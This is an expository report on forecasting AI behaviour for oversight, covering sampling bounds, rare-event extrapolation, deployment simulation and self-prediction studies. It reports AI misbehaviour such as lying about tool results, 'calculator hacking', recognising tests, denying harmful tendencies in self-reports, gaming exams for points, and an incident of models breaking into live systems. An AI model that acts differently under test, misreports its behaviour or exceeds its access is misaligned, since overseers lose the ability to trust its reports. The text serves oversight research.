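Demski has since moved closer to the situation the critic describes. The outline of his current research gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling what happens at leading AI companies. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. *Coherent care*, a February 2026 essay preparing for his next theorem, points out that people and AI systems may divide the world into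 different concepts, a difficulty that would hardly arise between a parent and a near-copy of itself. Like the eleventh-century observer with the sketch of an air conditioner, a human overseer could then be unable to state the property she wants the AI to preserve in terms that match how it reasons.

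## Forecasting behaviour from samples of it

An overseer who can't describe an agent's reasoning can still estimate how often it behaves in a certain way. She gives it many inputs, records how often it does the thing she is worried about, and assumes the rate will be similar in future. For example, to learn how often the purchasing agent pays forged invoices, she could slip 1,000 forgeries of her own into its work. If it pays 20, she can forecast that it will pay about 2% of similar forgeries. She doesn't need to know how it detects forgeries, and she doesn't need to detect them herself, because she knows which invoices she forged.

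Sampling therefore works across a large capability gap, as long as the overseer can tell whether the behaviour occurred. But the rate she measured holds only for inputs like the ones she tested, and a professional forger's invoices might fool the agent much more often.

### Models that nobody has trained yet

Sampling also requires an agent that already exists. To forecast a model that nobody has trained yet, researchers extrapolate from smaller or earlier ones, using formulas called scaling laws that relate performance to a model's size, data and computing power. These formulas are good at forecasting a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, but worse at forecasting how well it will do particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%).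 On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

More flexible methods do better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate from models' earlier results. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. However, developers train models further after the main run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this makes models with similar computing budgets differ widely. All these forecasts also concern test scores, and a good forecast of a model's arithmetic score reveals little about whether the model will lie about having checked its sums.

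### The rule of three

Once the model exists, a developer can run it through a million test conversations. Suppose it gives no dangerous advice in any of them. The true rate could still be above zero, because rare failures may not show up in a sample of that size. If the model gives dangerous advice in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test is the solution of

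(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A developer who finds no dangerous advice in a million test conversations can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three per million, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If users go on to hold a billion conversations, a rate of three per million would mean 3,000 cases of dangerous advice. To lower the limit to one case per billion, the developer would need three billion test conversations without dangerous advice, three times as many as in the deployment.

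The rule assumes that the test conversations are independent, that they come from the same mix as the real ones, and that the developer recognises every failure. A million slight variations on the same 100 questions would be much weaker evidence.

Asking each question only once can also mislead, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models. They first took one answer per question, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

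| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who kept asking could get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B to nearly three quarters of the questions. A developer who asked each question only once would have thought that the model refused almost all of them.

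### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Overseers can use repeated sampling to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because two prompts may both get a refusal in testing even though one would elicit the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a trillion.

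In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these top values grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
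3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each one, work out the share *S* of prompts that score at least that high. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative.
4. For a deployment with *n* prompts, find the score that only one prompt in *n* should reach. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives *ψ*<sub>*n*</sub> = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, *p*<sub>*n*</sub> = exp(−exp(−*ψ*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

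The straight line in the third step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight.

The formula means that −ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub> shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose a developer finds that the top 1% of her prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the top 0.1% have at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so to forecast further she multiplies it by two thirds again for each tenfold increase in *n*.

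| Number of prompts | Expected highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

She may never have seen a harmful response, but she can forecast that one of her first 100,000 users will find a prompt that elicits one about once in 60 attempts. She can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment, which can be high even if every prompt's elicitation probability is low. If each prompt gets one response, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>), where *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are now the elicitation probabilities of the individual prompts.

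To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, starting at 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The longest forecasts covered deployments about 1,000 times larger than the test.

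The new method's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This difference matters because a developer who underestimates the risk might release a dangerous model.

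The approach also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Answers to such questions may differ from what a model does when it can act.

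The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they differ. Angell and colleagues show that even small differences can matter. They had the model Grok-3 reword each harmful question in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but one rewording raised it to 19%. Including rewordings in the test helps. From 30% of the reworded questions, the researchers could accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%.

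### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer whose previous model is already in use can test a new one on the millions of prompts users have written. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. Another model grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The researchers use the rate of misbehaviour in this simulated deployment as their forecast of the rate after release. If the company releases the model, they grade its real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

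The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including content the models shouldn't produce, such as hate and extremism, and dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned.

The forecasts for the first three models were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The team registered them before the model's release in March 2026, then revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real GPT-5.4 results until the next day.

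The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. OpenAI's existing method was to test new models on "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, covering nine categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to those prompts, so the method forecast no change each time. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

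The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of a category and a model, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

Anyone who knew roughly which kinds of misbehaviour were common would also get a high correlation, because some are always much more common than others. Among GPT-5.4's responses, extremism occurred 4.6 times per 100,000 and fabricated facts 322 times. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, barely more than the 0.87 or so from repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

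The team's own test gave a similar result. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the observed counts were under it, and had predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did beat the estimates from challenging prompts, though only narrowly after the team corrected an error in those estimates. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones.

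| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. The method's worst failure, in the last row, was on calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. The simulation forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

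To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between this simulation and real use had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real one, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they had generated responses with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

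In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompt. A forecast for a whole release may therefore be wrong for a particular week.

The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. It is the only new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this is weak evidence about how many others such an audit would catch. Finding an unknown behaviour is also harder than counting a known one. If a known failure never appears in 700,000 conversations, the rule of three puts its rate below about 0.4 per 100,000. The team assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if the sample contained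 at least ten examples, so for up to ten new behaviours it could rule out only rates above 2.9 per 100,000.

### Whether the model can tell

If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, any sample of its behaviour in tests would be misleading. To see how recognisable the simulation was as a test, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, such as coding benchmarks and exam questions, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

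The researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. It included a claim to be undergoing an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with between 1.2% and 26.8% in conventional alignment tests. It included reasoning about the model's overseers in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. The simulated rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

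This is a large improvement over handwritten tests, but it applies most clearly to chat. An agent that uses tools can inspect its surroundings, so the simulation must also imitate whatever the agent deals with, such as a purchasing agent's suppliers. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems would avoid the need for a simulation, but the agent could then cause the harm that the overseer is trying to forecast.

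OpenAI's approach is to simulate the tools with another language model. The team tested this on about 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, using sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. It then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A more capable agent might still notice differences that this judge missed.

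Outside overseers have no access to a company's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse in a category 63.9% of the time. OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate.

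The method can't measure very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing an example.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Researchers have tried to estimate such small probabilities without running billions of conversations. One technique, importance sampling, is to sample answers from a second model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues made such a model by adding a fixed pattern to the original's internal activity, which made it more likely to answer harmful questions. Suppose the altered model has a 10% chance of giving a particular harmful answer and the original has a 0.001% chance. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts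 as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of answers sampled gives an estimate of how often the original gives harmful answers.

This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, even though 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. But the overseer needs access to the model's internals and still needs a judge that recognises harm.

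Angell and colleagues estimate how often a known question gets a harmful answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead estimate how often a random input leads to a particular output, using models that always give the same answer to the same input. The models were tiny, with up to four layers, and each output was a single word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

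Wu and Hilton's most successful methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the rare output. This search is as hard as finding a way to make the model misbehave, so it can fail when such inputs exist but are hard to find. Their other approach, which doesn't need to find such an input, splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other. 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling in their experiments, and it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

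*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirms both weaknesses. For the rarest outputs, searching for inputs often found nothing and so gave an estimate of zero, while recombining internal states tended to overestimate. The paper proposes reaching the rare event in stages. If one internal state in ten passes an easy threshold, one in ten of those passes a harder one, and so on for eight stages, the final probability is one in 100 million, although no single stage is rare. This method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might for a catastrophe, the recombining method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

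The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to make such estimates by analysing a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. An overseer could then estimate this probability from about three million samples, instead of the roughly 10<sup>18</sup> needed to count catastrophes directly.

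This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one cause produces all three, such as an agent deciding to bring them about, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC hopes eventually to train models until a robust estimate of the probability that they behave catastrophically is acceptably low. So far, its methods work on systems much simpler than the models people use.

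An overseer may also want to see examples of a rare behaviour, since its rate doesn't show what form it takes. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested methods for producing realistic examples with little compute. They generated a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They used simple text searches to find responses with features such as swearing or a Chinese character. From these they built 21 tasks, each on a behaviour that occurred in between about one in 100,000 and one in ten responses. Because they had so many genuine examples, they could check whether a method's examples were realistic and as varied as the real ones.

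No method reproduced the model's natural behaviour using little compute. Telling the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results differed from what it did when nobody asked. In one task, the genuine examples were explanations of a phrase that happened to include a swear word. The best set of instructions produced an insult instead, and altering the model's internal activity produced gibberish. Training the model on genuine examples gave much better results but took millions of runs, because someone first had to find the examples by ordinary sampling. The methods that took little compute also failed to match natural behaviour in models about 30 times larger.

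### Situations that earlier conversations don't contain

All these methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs in a given mix of situations. The overseer has to choose that mix, and past use may be a poor guide to the situations a more capable agent will end up in.

Suppose the club player collects 10,000 positions from games at her club and records Stockfish's next move in each. She could learn how often it sacrifices a piece in positions like these. But when Stockfish plays a whole game, its earlier moves lead to positions that club players rarely reach. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, for example, worked only because AlphaZero had prepared for it with the bishop's detour.

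Deployment simulation has a similar gap, because each replay begins with a conversation that an older model helped to write and covers only the new model's next response. The gap may be small for chat, since OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, and even the old WildChat conversations gave useful forecasts. But the models in the study had broadly similar capabilities, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

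The gap is likely to matter more for agents that work for hours and can act on the world. Suppose the new purchasing agent is the first one able to find a security flaw in a supplier's payment system. The old agent never found such a flaw, so its records contain no example of it deciding what to do about one. The overseer could replay a million old orders without a failure, but the rule of three would bound the failure rate only for orders like those.

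AI agents have already done things that few people would have thought to sample for. Xun and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Replaying ordinary chats would hardly have revealed this behaviour, because a model in an ordinary chat has no network to attack.

Developers can construct unusual situations, and OpenAI recommends doing so alongside its simulations. However, artificial tests are the easiest for models to recognise, and a failure in one doesn't show how often the situation will arise in real use. An overseer could also describe a situation to the agent and ask what it would do. In either case she has to think of the situation first, which is hardest when it depends on an ability she lacks.

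## Asking a model to predict itself

When an overseer describes a situation to an agent and asks what it would do, the agent is the forecaster, so the Deep Blue argument gives no reason to expect the forecast to fail. If the purchasing agent can spot a forgery that no human would notice, it can take that ability into account when it predicts whether it would pay the invoice. One short question might also replace thousands of test invoices.

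An agent's prediction of its own choice is useful only if the agent knows what it would do and reports it truthfully. An agent can be good at a task without knowing this. Most people can ride a bicycle, but few can say which way they first push the handlebars to turn left. An agent that does know what it would do might deliberately misreport it.

An overseer who has the exact invoice can run a copy of the agent on it. A self-prediction, meaning a model's forecast of its own output or behaviour, is more useful when running a copy would take days, or when she wants to know how often the agent would do something across thousands of situations she can't recreate.

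A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without having any special information about itself. Almost any chatbot could predict that it would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, because almost all chatbots refuse. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data lacks.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this definition into an experiment with four steps:

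1. Collect a model's responses to many prompts.
2. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to predict a feature of its response from the prompt alone, such as the response's second word.
3. Fine-tune a different model on the same examples, so that it learns to predict the first one.
4. Compare the two models' predictions on new prompts.

Models predicted themselves better than the outsiders did, even though both had learned from the same records. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access. But the method failed on longer responses, and the models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

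*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated the training with newer models and 30,000 examples. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer.

| Model | Most common answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
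| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Models can learn to predict their own replies, but only a comparison with an outside predictor can show that they have privileged access to themselves, and even that comparison is open to dispute. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) points out that the two models being compared may differ in their training data and built-in tendencies. Suppose model A tends to begin its replies with "Certainly" and model B with "Sure". A can predict how it will begin by following its own habit, while B has to overcome a different one. A could therefore predict its own replies better than B does without examining itself.

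If this explanation is right, a near-twin of A should predict A almost as well as A predicts itself. Song and colleagues studied models' knowledge of language, such as which sentences are acceptable. They found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what the similarity between models would explain.

Even an overseer who only wants a correct forecast may have reason to care why a model is good at predicting itself. If the reason is that the predictor and the agent are similar, she could instead ask a very similar model that she already trusts, such as an earlier version of the agent, and wouldn't have to rely on the agent's honesty.

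### Access to internal states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that the ability Binder and colleagues studied, predicting one's own response to a prompt, should be called "self-modeling", and that "introspection" should be kept for access to one's current internal states. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that one couldn't derive from training data alone. Lindsey finds this definition too weak because a model could meet it by drawing conclusions from its own earlier outputs, as anyone else could.

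Lindsey prefers a definition from another 2025 paper by Song and colleagues. The definition requires a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model could always run it to get the answer.

To test for introspection in the narrower sense, Lindsey added patterns to Claude models' internal activity, such as one associated with text in capital letters, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In those cases, it reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed it.

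In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) considers it unresolved whether models can introspect, and instead trained them to answer questions about their internal workings whose answers researchers can check. Some models route each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and one question was which expert ranked highest for a particular word. Random guessing among 256 experts would be right about once in 256 attempts, but models quickly learned to answer.

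Both experiments suggest that models can have some access to what is happening inside them. But an overseer usually wants to know what an agent will do in the future, and a model that can name its active experts may still be unable to predict how often it would pay a forged invoice.

### Predicting a conclusion before reasoning to it

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can change the answer. If a model could predict its answer, an overseer could step in before the model finished reasoning.

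Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this with 196 ethical dilemmas on which three AI judges disagreed. Each dilemma had two options, and the researchers asked models for the probability that they would choose each one. They collected three answers:

- the model's conclusion after reasoning step by step, averaged over ten attempts
- its forecast of that conclusion, made without reasoning
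- its immediate answer to the dilemma, also without reasoning

The immediate answer is a control. A model whose reasoning rarely changed its mind could forecast its conclusion by repeating its first reaction.

The researchers measured how far each quick answer was from the eventual conclusion using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). Here *p* is the eventual probability of an option and *q* is its probability in the quick answer. The divergence is the average extra surprise from expecting *q* when the truth is *p*. If a model ends up 80% in favour of option A, a forecast of 70% would have a divergence of 0.04 bits, and an immediate answer of 50% would have one of 0.28 bits.

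GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its conclusions than its immediate answers were, so it wasn't just repeating its first reaction. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, forecasting spread the model's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. The researchers copied this attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer, and found that it accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the forecast and the immediate answer. They conjecture that wider attention broadens the analysis, as reasoning would. If so, the forecast may be a quick, rough version of the reasoning rather than a report of a conclusion the model has already reached.

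Across this and three other tasks, including predicting a particular word of a reply, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, because most of the other models came from different developers and would have had different habits.

### Predicting rates across many situations

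An overseer may care less about one reply than about a rate, such as how often the purchasing agent would give in to a supplier who kept complaining. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know such rates, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Their twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with these last three each tested both with and without reasoning.

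In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers exam questions on 57 subjects. Whenever it is right, the user insists on a different answer. The model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of correct answers it then abandons. The researchers also ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations.

They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and measured rates rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means the forecasts don't help identify where the behaviour is more common, as when a model predicts the same rate everywhere.

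| Information used | Forecaster and subject | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | Model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Model, about itself | 0.24 |
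| The exact test questions | Model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Simple average | 0.53 |

Plain self-reports were almost useless for predicting the models' behaviour. Showing models the exact questions helped, but they did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general. Their forecasts about themselves also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models apply to themselves a general theory of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about AI assistants.

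The larger models were not clearly better at this. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them fairly, the larger models' self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

The best forecast averaged the other models' measured rates, without asking the model being predicted. It is available only if someone has already tested those models in the same situations, and it works best when models behave alike. For exam accuracy it reached 0.83, because the hard subjects are hard for every model.

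Asking models to predict themselves failed in an evaluation where they acted as airline agents and simulated customers kept demanding things that the airline's policy forbade. Models differed greatly in which requests they gave in to. The other models' average had a correlation of −0.09 with a model's own rates, so self-knowledge would have been especially valuable. But even when models saw the exact opening of each case, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with their actual rates. Both figures are rough because there were only seven test cases. The models also had to forecast a long conversation from its first message.

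Blandfort and Pawar also tried sampling. They had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured what each model did in them. The resulting rates had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the real ones, though the correlation was 0.56 on a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. An overseer without realistic test cases therefore can't rely on invented ones to make up for poor self-reports.

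### Denial and flattery

A model that can predict its own behaviour might still give bad forecasts to avoid admitting to something. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model reports how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. Comparing its answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate for that behaviour without a direct admission. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with real behaviour. This suggests that the models had little hidden ability to predict themselves, although the researchers say they can't fully separate inability from deliberate misreporting.

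The self-reports were biased as well as uninformative. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and exam accuracy 7 points higher. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, every model predicted that it would never misbehave, and these predictions were 42 points too low on average.

A more explicit question could make a model more likely to deny its own behaviour. One evaluation measured how often models, to earn more points, chose an exam answer they believed was wrong. A small Gemini model predicted that it would do this 75% of the time on average. When the question spelled out the behaviour, its prediction fell to zero.

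Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the bias, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate. When questions only described the situation, the average error was 27 points for predictions about agents in general and 25 points for models' predictions about themselves. The general question is therefore much more useful for identifying which situations are riskier than for estimating how large the risk is.

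### Training that changes the behaviour

Developers could try to teach a model how often it gives certain answers. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested whether each model could predict its own bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when that required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". The forecasts improved for all four models. The correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its actual bias rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

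The training also changed the bias that the models were learning to predict. Gemma's bias moved by an average of 5 percentage points and Llama's by 27, so Llama's forecasts partly described its behaviour before training. Training it again on its new behaviour might change that behaviour again. The developer needs a fixed point, meaning a model that still behaves as its training records describe after learning from them.

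The lessons were also narrow. Training on one family of questions didn't produce a general improvement in other evaluations.

### A separate role for reporting on the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a different kind of training, which adds a third role, called the observer, to the usual user and assistant in conversations with the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same neural network as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. The assistant never sees these questions or answers. Because the roles are separate, developers can reward the observer only for accuracy, while the assistant keeps its usual aims, such as being helpful.

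The first stage of training used about 50,000 examples. In half of them, the observer had to answer questions about what the assistant would do next. To make these, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write questions and answers about what the responses had in common. In the other half, the assistant was instructed to show some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the assistant's response without seeing the instructions.

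In the second stage, the observer learned to reason before answering. For some questions, it had to estimate how likely a behaviour would be if the prompt were edited in a particular way. Its reward was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* was its stated probability and *y* was the rate in fresh samples from the assistant, adjusted slightly because the samples were small. This formula rewards calibration because the best strategy is to state the true rate. Throughout both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep responding as the original model did.

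The observer was tested mainly on behaviour that had already occurred, such as lying or cheating on a coding task. It was scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the observer gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that shows the behaviour than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

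A monitor can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. In one test, the assistant lied in 73 cases and was honest in 3,983, and the researchers kept only 73 of the honest cases to balance the set. A monitor that caught 80% of the lies and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest answers would look good on the balanced set. On the full set, it would flag about 58 lies and 398 honest answers, so about one alarm in eight would be real.

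The observer's mean AUROC over five evaluations was 0.907. The same training applied to the assistant, with no separate role, gave 0.877, and general honesty training gave 0.864. These figures come from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a probability, its score fell to 0.823.

The paper also reports a forecasting test, in which each method received only a prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the coming response, such as how it would begin. The test had 489 questions, and the published example has four options. One of the methods was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

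| Method | Judging past responses (mean AUROC) | Forecasting responses (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 63% |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model | 0.828 | 48% |
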